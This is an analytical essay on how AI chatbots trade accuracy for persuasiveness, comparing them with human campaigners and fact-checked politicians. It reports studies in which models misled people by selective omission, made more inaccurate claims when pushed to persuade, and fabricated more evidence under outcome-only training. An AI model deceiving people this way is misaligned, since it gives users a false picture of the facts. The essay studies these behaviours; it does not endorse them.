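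Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants:

probability that the result points to guilt = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

probability of guilt, given that result = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60. If the investigation implicated one more innocent person, the probability that an implicated defendant is guilty would fall to 30/61, or 49%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

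The prosecutor has doubled the conviction rate compared with a perfect investigation, without saying anything false or hiding any result. The judge hasn't been misled either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. When the judge thinks there is a 50% chance of guilt, that probability is correct. Over all cases, the judge's belief averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation.

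The result changes if the judge doesn't know how the prosecutor chose the evidence. Suppose a forensic test always implicates the guilty and implicates an innocent person 10% of the time. The prosecutor runs five independent tests and reports only one that implicates the defendant, while the judge believes there was only one test:

judge's belief = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%

correct probability = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9⁵)) = 51%

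The reported result is true, but the judge is far too confident because four tests were left out. Someone talking to a chatbot is usually in a similar position. A reader told only about Norwick's 40% can't tell whether the model checked one city or five.

A warning can give people some of the knowledge they lack. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models may present information selectively, and a specific one that also told people which side the model was instructed to argue for. But someone who knows that a persuader is selecting evidence still doesn't know how much it left out. The judge could know that the prosecutor had run several tests and still not know whether the correct probability was 69% (two tests) or 33% (twenty).

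### One headline and 55 million views

Misleading truths can also do more harm than lies if many more people see them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effects of both in a study of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook, published in Science in 2024. They defined a story's impact as a combination of exposure and persuasive influence. In simplified form,

average effect per user = total of (views × effect per view) / number of users.

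MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers estimated the effect of headlines on people's intention to get vaccinated. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories and measured whether this intention changed. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of 2021, then combined the predictions with Facebook's view counts.

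CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that headlines reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated more if they suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not they were true. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Flagged links lowered intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

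We can roughly check the smaller figure. False claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points in the experiments, and 8.7 million views spread over 233 million users is 0.037 views each, so the average drop would be 0.037 times 1.5, or 0.056 points. The larger figure is 46 times the smaller one. Unflagged links had a weaker effect per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million. One Chicago Tribune headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, had 54.9 million views. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article.

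However, the unflagged stories probably included some false ones from sites with low credibility ratings, which received 5.1% of all views, about 138 million. The estimate also assumes that effects measured in a survey add up across repeated views on Facebook, and it covers only links. So it's good evidence that fact-checkers' flags missed most of the harmful content, but weaker evidence about how much of that content was strictly accurate.

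Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on a clearer case of missing context. Before the 2020 US election, a popular Facebook story reported that someone had found military ballots in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. This was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Measuring a false impression

One way to measure misleadingness is to have judges read whole messages or conversations, as Jones and colleagues did with conversations in which advisors argued for assigned answers. Their judges found misleading statements in 37% of the AI's conversations and false ones in 51%. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations with AI or human advisors contained misleading statements but no false ones. We would expect so few from advisors who were free to lie, so this result is weak evidence of what a model would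 do under a truth constraint.

Misleading statements were associated with 1.58 times higher odds of success after adjustment for the other features the judges tagged. False statements had no significant association of their own. But judges agreed less about misleading statements than about any other feature, whether the judges were people or language models (κ = 0.36, α = 0.44). Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance:

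κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each flag 37% of conversations, they would agree 53% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.36 means they agree about 70% of the time. When one flags a conversation, the other flags it only about 60% of the time.

Judges generally agree more about visible features than subjective ones. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a human and a language model agreed closely on how much a chatbot used named sources and numbers (weighted κ = 0.90), but less on how much it appealed to morals and values (0.58). In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), language models labelling persuasion strategies generally agreed with each other less than people did, especially on the more subjective strategies. The researchers therefore counted a strategy only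 when all the models agreed it was present. This rule reduces false alarms but could miss many real cases. If three judges each independently caught 70% of misleading messages, all three would catch only 34% of them.

Scoring omissions requires less judgement about the message but needs a list of relevant facts. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how a goal distorts messages that a model bases on facts, has such a list for each scenario. GPT-5.5 proposed candidate facts, and the researchers reviewed them and revised or replaced some. A simple score for any list of this kind would be

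slant = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included.

The Norwick message includes all four favourable facts and none of the unfavourable ones, so its slant is 100 points, the maximum. This measure depends on the judgement of whoever writes the list about which facts matter. Counting facts would also miss distortions from the order of arguments and the precision of numbers, both of which *JANUS* uses.

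The most direct method is to test what readers believe afterwards. In *Persuasion at Play* (2025), people read claims along with persuasive text written by a language model, then said whether they believed each claim. The measure is

correctness rate = claims judged correctly / all claims judged.

The share of claims that readers judge correctly can be used to detect misleading text, however it misleads, but only if there is a baseline. Readers who get 60% of claims right were misled if similar people who haven't read the text get 70% right, and informed if those people get 50% right. Costello and colleagues' measure works similarly. An automated check rated 91% of their participants' theories false, so a participant whose belief increased had usually become less accurate.

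Whether bus travel should be free has no correct answer, but researchers could test readers' beliefs about the relevant facts by asking how much ridership rose on average across the five cities, or what a full year would cost. Such tests seem the best way to establish whether a message misled people, and a list of omitted facts could then help explain why. Abdulhai and colleagues' results support this, since their measure of the buyer's beliefs matched human judgements of deception better than a count of false statements did.

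### Advocates and assistants

One objection is that all advocacy involves choosing which facts to present. A defence lawyer doesn't present the prosecution's case, and no 200-word message can include everything relevant. If every omission counted as deception, all advocacy would be deceptive.

But some omissions matter much more than others. Leaving out the other four cities quadruples the apparent effect on ridership, but nobody is misled if the colour of Norwick's buses goes unmentioned. A reasonable test is whether a listener who learned the missing fact would change their mind about something important. Giving both sides equal space is a worse test, because a message that did this on whether smoking causes cancer would be misleading.

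The standard could also depend on the speaker's role. People expect a declared advocate to be one-sided, can discount what it says, and may hear from the other side later. An assistant is different because people ask it questions to find out the answer. Requiring balance may be too strict for a campaign's chatbot, but it seems right for a general assistant, which should volunteer facts that would probably change the user's conclusion.

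Even an advocate might owe a straight answer to a direct question. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined having paltered about a car's engine. They rated their conduct as less ethical if the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems than if the buyer had assumed it did and asked only about dents (2.74 versus 3.41 on a seven-point scale). Under this standard, the bus campaign's chatbot could focus on Norwick, but if someone asked what usually happens to ridership, it would have to mention the other cities.

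Many chatbots combine the two roles. A shop's chatbot is there both to answer questions and to make sales, and customers may not know which it is doing.

### What an accuracy reward leaves out

Suppose a model can send either the Norwick message or a fuller version that adds the four missing facts. Say the original moves listeners by 6 points and the fuller version by 3. Every claim in both versions scores 100, so with the reward from the previous section they earn

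original: 6 + 100λ

fuller version: 3 + 100λ

The original, misleading message scores three points more whatever the value of λ, so training would still favour it even if the developer made accuracy a thousand times more important.

Rewarding accurate claims therefore removes part of the tradeoff, but the model can still gain persuasiveness by leaving facts out. The part it removes can be large. GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate, though it still raised belief in them. How much of the tradeoff remains depends on the conclusion. If ridership had risen by about 40% in all five cities, mentioning the other four would probably make the message more persuasive. The incentive to omit facts is strongest when the full evidence for a conclusion is weak, and a model that is free to lie also gains the most from lying in those cases.

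No published experiment appears to have trained a model to persuade using only accurate claims and then tested whether it omitted more. The closest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, whose penalties reduced misrepresentation less than they reduced coercion, but misrepresentation includes distorting evidence as well as omitting it.

A reward for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used, could favour the fuller version if the developer gave their mistakes enough weight. But it would work only for the beliefs the developer thought to test. If the developer tested beliefs about ridership but not about cost, the model could learn to mention all five cities and still tell people that free buses would add only £2 million to this year's budget.

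## How the tradeoff differs between models

The UK experiments included enough models to compare persuasiveness with accuracy. Among open models that had been through the same training, the more persuasive ones were usually more accurate. We would expect the reverse if persuasive models had to be inaccurate.

### Larger open models improved on both measures

Hackenburg and colleagues took twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families and trained them all on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. They measured a model's size by the computation that went into its original training. Their figures for these models follow a common rule of thumb:

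compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as many. Size here means training compute, so a model trained on more text can count as larger even if it has fewer parameters. Llama3-8B, for example, took twice as much compute as Qwen1.5-14B.

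Each tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), or about 6.8 points over the whole range of compute. The larger models were also reliably more accurate, so persuasion and accuracy can rise together.

Greater knowledge could explain why the larger models were both more accurate and more persuasive. But larger models also write better and follow conversations better, so the result doesn't show that their greater accuracy made them more persuasive.

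It also doesn't show that a given model can become more persuasive without losing accuracy, since selecting the Llama models' replies with a reward model made them less accurate. Getting the same 2.32-point gain in persuasion by making the model larger instead would take roughly 18 times the compute and would probably raise accuracy.

Imitating the most persuasive conversations had a different effect again, and the two methods can be combined:

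| Change to the Llama models | Persuasive effect | Share of claims accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Both, if the effects simply add up | +2.58 | +2.67 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that selection and imitation training changed each other's effects on persuasion. If the same is true of accuracy, someone who compared only the original and fully trained models would see both persuasion and accuracy improve and conclude that there was no tradeoff. But selection would still be lowering accuracy by 2.2 points, and the larger gain from imitation training would be hiding that loss.

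### The developers' own models

Among models that companies had themselves trained for conversation, size made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. The estimated effect was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The sizes are uncertain because most companies don't publish them. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly relied on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied Epoch's figure for GPT-4 by ten because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

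The last UK study compared four of these models:

| Model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 points | about 89% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 points | lowest of the four |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | about 81% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 points | about 76% |

The accuracy figures are approximate. For GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, they are weighted averages of the results for the information prompt and the other seven prompts, assuming each prompt was used in an eighth of the conversations. The figure for the older GPT-4o is the newer model's figure plus 12.53 points, the difference in accuracy between the two.

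Among the three OpenAI models, accuracy falls almost linearly, by about four points for each point of persuasion gained. Grok-3 is well below this trend, and GPT-4.5 was both more persuasive and more accurate than Grok-3. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, is even further below it. With reward-model selection, Llama-3.1-8B was as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, with an effect of about 9 points, but roughly 30% of its claims were inaccurate even before selection, compared with about 11% for GPT-4o.

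### Why the two versions of GPT-4o don't reveal a price

The two versions of GPT-4o look like the best evidence for a steep tradeoff. They are supposedly the same size, so the main difference should be OpenAI's post-training. In a direct comparison, the March version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. This persuasion gap is slightly larger than the gap between the averages in the table.

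However, outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. A single change might have made the model both more persuasive and less accurate, for example by leading it to make more claims. Or one change might have made it better at conversation, and so more persuasive, while a separate change made it less accurate. In that case, OpenAI could have made the model more persuasive without losing accuracy.

We can write a model's accuracy as

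accuracy = a − b × persuasive effect

where *a* is the model's general reliability and *b* is the accuracy it loses for each extra point of persuasion. If both versions have the same *b*, the difference between them is

−12.53 = change in a − 3.50 × b.

There are two unknowns and only one equation. At b = 1, about the rate for reward-model selection with the Llama models, the March version was 9 points less reliable for reasons unrelated to persuasion. At b = 3.6, its extra persuasiveness explains the whole loss. At b = 7, the March version was actually 12 points *more* reliable, but its greater persuasiveness hid the improvement. The last value isn't absurd. The information prompt lowered this version's accuracy by 16 points, and across all models it raised persuasion by only 2.3 points compared with the plain prompt. (It probably raised this version's persuasion by more than that, so 7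 is likely too high.)

The information prompt alone can't explain the gap between the versions. Even with the other prompts, only 78% of the March version's claims were accurate, about 10 points below the older version's overall average.

Some of the gap could also come from how the claims were checked. Professional fact-checkers validated the automated checker on 198 messages, all from the August version of GPT-4o, so their close agreement with it doesn't establish that the checker was equally reliable on the March version's claims. If the checker couldn't confirm an obscure but true claim and scored it at exactly 50, the claim would count as inaccurate. This would lower the measured accuracy of a model that stated more obscure facts, though there is no direct evidence that it happened often.

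### GPT-4.5 in two studies

GPT-4.5 took part in two of the UK studies, and its accuracy differed by 12 to 16 points between them:

| Model and study | Accurate with other prompts | Accurate with information prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Study 2 | 70% | 56% | 14 points |
| GPT-4.5, Study 3 | 82% | 72% | 10 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025), Study 3 | 78% | 62% | 16 points |

It isn't clear why. Both studies used the same 697 political positions and eight persuasion strategies, and the same kind of automated checker to score the claims. Both were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI may have changed the model between the studies, or the checker may have become more lenient. The checker searched the web over about seven weeks, so its search results could have changed too.

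In Study 2, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated 80 times as much compute. About 81% of GPT-3.5's claims were accurate, the same share as for GPT-4.5 in Study 3. If GPT-4.5 scored higher in Study 3 because the model had changed, GPT-3.5's lead would depend on which version of GPT-4.5 was tested. If it scored higher because the checker had become more lenient, GPT-3.5 would presumably have scored higher in Study 3 as well and kept its lead.

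The effect of the information prompt is more trustworthy, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same model under different prompts within each study. Anything that raised or lowered all of GPT-4.5's scores should have affected both groups of prompts. The effect looks even more stable when measured in odds. The prompt raised the odds of an inaccurate claim by a factor of 1.8 in both Study 2 (from 30:70 to 44:56) and Study 3 (from 18:82 to 28:72). For the March version of GPT-4o, the factor was 2.2.

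Prompting for facts lowered accuracy significantly less in the August version of GPT-4o than in other models. That version also added fewer claims and gained less persuasiveness. So the models that added the most claims gained the most persuasiveness and lost the most accuracy, as expected if models become less accurate because they run out of true claims.

### The models of 2026

The debater experiments used newer models. The June version of that study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the older GPT-4o. With the information prompt, the models averaged 13.9 points of persuasion over the first two experiments, compared with 10.6 in 2025. They also made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with just over 25 for the March version of GPT-4o.

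We can't attribute the whole increase to better models, because the debaters had picked the positions they expected to argue best. Conversations also lasted longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of 9 in 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most effective persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the models "varied widely" in accuracy, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The models had the same persuasion strategy, so it can't account for that spread. We can't infer from the spread alone whether the more persuasive models were less accurate. At 37 claims per conversation, listeners would hear about two inaccurate claims from a model that is 95% accurate and about eleven from one that is 70% accurate.

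*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports the clearest figures for a single recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model had 95.7% accuracy and a 12.6-point persuasive effect, both higher than for any of the four 2025 models in the earlier table.

Terra's persuasive effect is probably too high for a fair comparison, because the researchers chose issues on which the 2025 models had been especially persuasive. Even if we reduce it by 30%, to 8.8 points, Terra is still slightly more persuasive than the August version of GPT-4o and about 7 points more accurate. But it isn't necessarily more persuasive than every system from 2025. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the UK experiments reached 15.9 points, although around 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

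Differences in checking are harder to adjust for, because a better checker could raise a model's score by finding sources for obscure truths or lower it by catching subtle errors. Researchers could measure the effect by running a current checker on a sample of the 2025 claims. But an improvement in checking would have to be very large to explain the whole difference between 62% for the March version of GPT-4o and 95.7% for Terra, both with the information prompt. The frontier has therefore probably moved outward, at least for the best recent models.

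Terra made more claims per message than were made in the 2025 experiments, but its listeners probably heard fewer false ones. Its messages contained about 0.09 inaccurate claims each (4.3% of 2.01 claims), compared with about 0.13 in the 2025 experiments (19% of 0.70 claims).

### Whether pushing a newer model still lowers its accuracy

A model with a better frontier can still face a tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy. Terra might be more accurate than GPT-4o at every level of persuasiveness and still become less accurate when prompted to be more persuasive. Testing this requires comparing Terra's results under the information prompt with its results under a milder prompt.

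If the information prompt still multiplies the odds of an inaccurate claim by 1.8 to 2.2, as it did in 2025, Terra would be about 98% accurate with the other prompts, and the information prompt would lower its accuracy by only about 2 points. A drop that small would be hard to notice, even though the prompt's proportional effect had not changed. Alternatively, Terra may have enough information about these issues that asking for more facts does not lower its accuracy.

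A fairly small experiment could distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 400 conversations per prompt would reliably detect a 2-point drop. The debater experiments could also provide a comparison within the same models, since limiting the AI's speed and message length cut the number of claims it made by two-thirds. If accuracy rose under those limits, the newer models were probably still running out of good claims.

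A prompt also puts fairly weak pressure on a model to persuade. Outcome-only training puts much stronger pressure on it, and greatly increased fabrication in the Old Bailey experiments. The Qwen3 models trained there were newer than most of the open models in the UK experiments, but they were still small. The prosecutor also had a fixed list of evidence, so a larger model couldn't have used extra knowledge to find more real evidence, as it might in an argument about public policy.

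The most useful experiment would test several current models under different amounts of pressure to persuade: a plain persuasion prompt, the information prompt, and the information prompt with reward-model selection. Selection could be stronger than it was in 2025, when the reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest choosing among replies from different prompts would probably work better, because those replies would vary more.

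To compare models, all of them should argue for the same positions, and one checker should score every claim. This would give each model its own curve of accuracy against persuasion. One model could be more accurate than another at every level of persuasion and still become less accurate as it becomes more persuasive.

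## Whether human political persuaders face the same tradeoff

A chatbot that gets a fifth of its claims wrong could be more or less accurate than a human campaigner, depending on how often campaigners are wrong. The fairest comparison would check every claim both make. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their contest between AI and expert persuaders, running everyone's messages through the same automated fact-checker. However, their main text gives only the general comparison mentioned earlier, with no accuracy figure for any group of people.

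### False claims per conversation

They do report the number of claims, and the differences are so large that accuracy hardly matters to the total. The table combines the real numbers of claims with three hypothetical levels of accuracy:

| Persuader | Claims per conversation | False claims at 95% accuracy | At 80% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | about 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
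| Debaters after coaching | about 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| AI at human speed | about 12 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AI at full speed | about 37 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 14.8 |

People could be less accurate than models and still misinform their listeners less if they make fewer claims. A debater who made three claims and got them all wrong would tell each listener fewer falsehoods than a model making claims at full speed with 90% accuracy.

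People made few claims partly because they type slowly and partly by choice. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the ones that relied mostly on facts. Even so, the groups of people who made more claims were more persuasive on average, as with the AI models.

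The comparison is incomplete without knowing whether people also become less accurate as they make more claims. The coached debaters would be a good test because they were competing to change opinions, and the coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, which is fairly close to an outcome-only reward. They then made 54% more claims. If a smaller share of those claims was accurate, people probably face something like the models' tradeoff.

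Jones and colleagues offer a rougher comparison from their reasoning questions. Judges found false statements in 49% of conversations with human advisors and 51% of those with AI advisors. The AI figure includes many conversations with advisors instructed to be wrong every time, an instruction no human advisor received. After adjustment for this and for the answer each advisor had to defend, human advisors were more likely than the models to say something false. In one conversation, a human advisor defended the correct answer with mistaken reasoning and persuaded the listener.

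These advisors were ordinary participants discussing subjects such as physics and probability, so their behavior tells us little about politicians. But it is a reason not to assume people are accurate by default. For comparison, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found at least one claim scoring 50 or below in about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Terra's political conversations.

### Why politicians' ratings are hard to use

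Fact-checkers have rated politicians for years, but they choose which claims to check and have little reason to choose obviously true ones. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, mention that the newspaper Le Monde corrected 19 misleading statements by Marine Le Pen after a single televised debate. We can't turn that count into an accuracy rate without knowing how many claims she made.

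Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, followed 1,169 US state legislators for about eleven weeks before the 2012 election. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated statements by only 26 of them, and 18 of those 26 received a rating of "half true" or worse. If we treat these as 26 separate claims, 69% were inaccurate, but the share among all the legislators' claims depends on how strongly PolitiFact prefers doubtful ones:

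odds that a checked claim is inaccurate = k × odds that any claim is inaccurate

Here PolitiFact is k times as likely to check an inaccurate claim as an accurate one. The observed odds are 18 to 8, or 2.25.

| k | Share of all claims that would be inaccurate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 4% |

Nobody knows the value of k, so the same ratings could come from politicians far less accurate than GPT-4o was with the information prompt, or from politicians as accurate as GPT-5.6 Terra.

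PolitiFact also holds politicians to a stricter standard than the models faced. Its "half true" rating covers statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context, and an automated checker that scores claims one at a time would pass some of these. A fair comparison would require checking every claim in a random sample of speeches and leaflets with the checker used for models.

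### Correcting Marine Le Pen

A politician benefits from a false claim if it wins people over and they don't turn against her when they learn the truth. To study this, Barrera and colleagues recruited 2,480 French voters in March 2017, a month before the first round of the presidential election. The voters lived in five regions where Le Pen's far-right party was strong, and the researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group read three of Le Pen's statements about immigration, another read official facts on the same subjects, a third read the statements followed by the facts, and a control group read nothing.

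In one statement, Le Pen said that 99% of the people in pictures of arriving migrants were men, and that men who leave their families behind must be coming for money. According to the UN refugee agency, 58% of the migrants who crossed the Mediterranean in 2015 were men.

These are the differences from the control group, in percentage points:

| Text | Believed refugees come for economic reasons | Intended to vote for Le Pen | Intended to vote for Le Pen, among people who had overestimated immigrant unemployment |
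|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen's statements | +13 | +5 | +8 |
| Le Pen's statements, then official facts | +7 | +5 | +7 |
| Official facts only | no clear change | no decrease | +5 |

After seeing the corrections, voters trusted the official figures more than Le Pen's, and most could repeat the official ones later. The corrections also halved the effect of her statements on what people thought refugees wanted, but they did not reduce her gain in voting intentions.

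Barrera and colleagues think this is mainly because any text about immigration, true or false, makes voters think about an issue on which Le Pen appeals to them. The last column supports this, since official facts alone raised her support among people who had overestimated immigrant unemployment.

If that explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that false claims win votes. Correcting Le Pen's figures lost her no votes, but no group read her argument with accurate figures, so we can't tell whether the false ones had won her any. An accurate version might have won her just as many votes, especially as the official text contained some material that helped her case, including an unemployment rate of 18.1% for immigrants and 9.1% for everyone else. One of her three statements was also mostly an appeal to the memory of French people who fought in the Second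 World War, which is hard to call false.

The researchers also measured voting intentions right after people read the texts. They expect the effects to shrink with time, and far less than 5 points may remain by polling day. In the debater experiments, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again 5 to 10 months later.

### Correcting Donald Trump

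The finding that corrections change beliefs but not support also appears in the United States. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report two experiments they ran during the 2016 presidential campaign. In the first, people read a news article about Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising steeply. Some read a version that added that the homicide rate in 2015 was half the rate in 1991. Others read both the statistic and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissing it. In the second, the researchers encouraged people to watch a presidential debate and showed them a correction about jobs in Michigan and Ohio the same night.

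Both corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters and even after Manafort's reply. Neither measurably changed what people thought of Trump.

Trump may be an unusual case. Reason magazine quotes the researchers' caution that he was already notorious for exaggeration, so his supporters may already have had excuses for him. The researchers also didn't test a correction of his opponent, Hillary Clinton. A politician known for being careful with facts might lose more from a correction.

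More recently, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues confirmed the effect on beliefs using survey data from around the 2020 and 2022 US elections. They found that fact-checks shifted even Trump supporters' views about election fraud.

Voters can be reasonable in continuing to support a candidate whose false claim has been corrected. Someone who agrees with a candidate on taxes, courts and immigration has little reason to switch sides over one wrong crime figure. But this means that voters alone may not punish false claims enough to deter them.

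### Warning legislators that fact-checkers are watching

The 2012 study of state legislators, which tested deterrence, is the nearest human equivalent to adding a penalty for inaccuracy to a model's reward. Nyhan and Reifler sent about a third of the legislators three letters between August and October. Each letter reminded them that PolitiFact operated in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation or lose them votes, and included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". According to the journalism institute Poynter (2013), the letter said that lying politicians put their careers at risk, "but only when those lies are exposed."

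The other legislators received either no letters or letters that mentioned a study of politicians' accuracy but no fact-checkers. These two groups showed no significant difference, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them:

| Outcome before the election | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

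The warnings reduced public criticism by about 55%, a large effect for a few letters. But the group without warnings was twice as big, so if the warnings had no effect, we would have expected about 11 criticised legislators in the warned group, only roughly six more than there were. Nyhan and Reifler used one-sided tests, which can detect only a reduction. Their p-value of .028 for the combined outcome would be about .056 in an ordinary two-sided test, so the result is suggestive at best.

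The experiment also measured whether someone criticised a legislator's claims, which is only a rough guide to whether the claims were false. PolitiFact and the media search identified entirely different legislators, so each probably missed most of those who made false claims. The warned legislators didn't get less press coverage or significantly fewer PolitiFact ratings overall, which suggests that they weren't just keeping quiet. However, they may have switched to vaguer statements with less to check, as Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge. A model that is penalised for each false claim can also avoid the penalty by making vaguer statements.

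The experiment is some evidence that penalties make politicians more accurate. But nobody measured whether the legislators' messages also became less persuasive, so we don't know how much persuasion, if any, they gave up.

### What restrains people, and when

A penalty deters a false claim when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from the claim.

If a claim has a 3% chance of exposure, the penalty for exposure must be about 33 times the gain from the claim to deter the speaker. Deterring politicians therefore depends on penalties that are rare but large. The penalties in the Old Bailey experiments, by contrast, were modest but very likely.

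Legislators probably responded to the letters to protect their reputations, even though voters in presidential elections seem forgiving. A state legislator gets little press, so one bad rating can be much of what voters hear about them that year, while Trump and Le Pen were in the news every day. The legislators may also have overestimated how much a bad rating would hurt them.

A model can have a reputation too. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisors gained more from a good track record than human advisors did. But an AI's mistakes seem to damage its reputation only if people find out about them, which rarely happens after a private conversation. A company such as OpenAI has a reputation to protect across all its conversations, but a campaign's chatbot may exist for only a few weeks.

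A politician's opponents also hear the politician's claims and can use fact-checks of them in their own advertising. When a model talks to someone privately, only that person sees the message, and the model can tell the next person something different. The law still applies to whoever runs the chatbot, but someone has to find the false claim first, and many false political claims are legal. British election law, for instance, forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character but not false statistics about a policy.

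Speed limits human persuaders in live conversation, but not models. This limit matters less in ordinary campaigning, where people can prepare material in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed their human persuaders more than real campaigns would. But every copy of a prepared leaflet contains the same claims, so one fact-check covers them all, whereas a chatbot writes new claims for each listener.

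People may also have scruples about lying. In the paltering experiments described earlier, many participants gave up expected profit to avoid an outright lie. Ordinary post-training may make a model similarly reluctant, but the Old Bailey results suggest that training it only to persuade can erode that reluctance.

Most of these restraints come from speaking in public. A canvasser on a doorstep has no opponent listening and may never meet the voter again. The canvasser is therefore in much the same position as the chatbot, as were the anonymous debaters, though people and chatbots differ in speed and scruples.

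The evidence on human persuaders is thin, but it suggests that the tradeoff depends on whether false claims are penalized, rather than being inherent in persuasion. People and models seem to have a similar incentive to sacrifice accuracy, because listeners respond to the number of claims and rarely punish false ones. How much accuracy a speaker sacrifices probably depends on who else will see the claims.

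A campaign could put its chatbot under some of the same pressure by publishing what the chatbot says. Full transcripts would be a problem because they often contain personal data, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 of theirs. But opponents and fact-checkers could check the chatbot's factual claims from a public list that leaves out what the listeners said.
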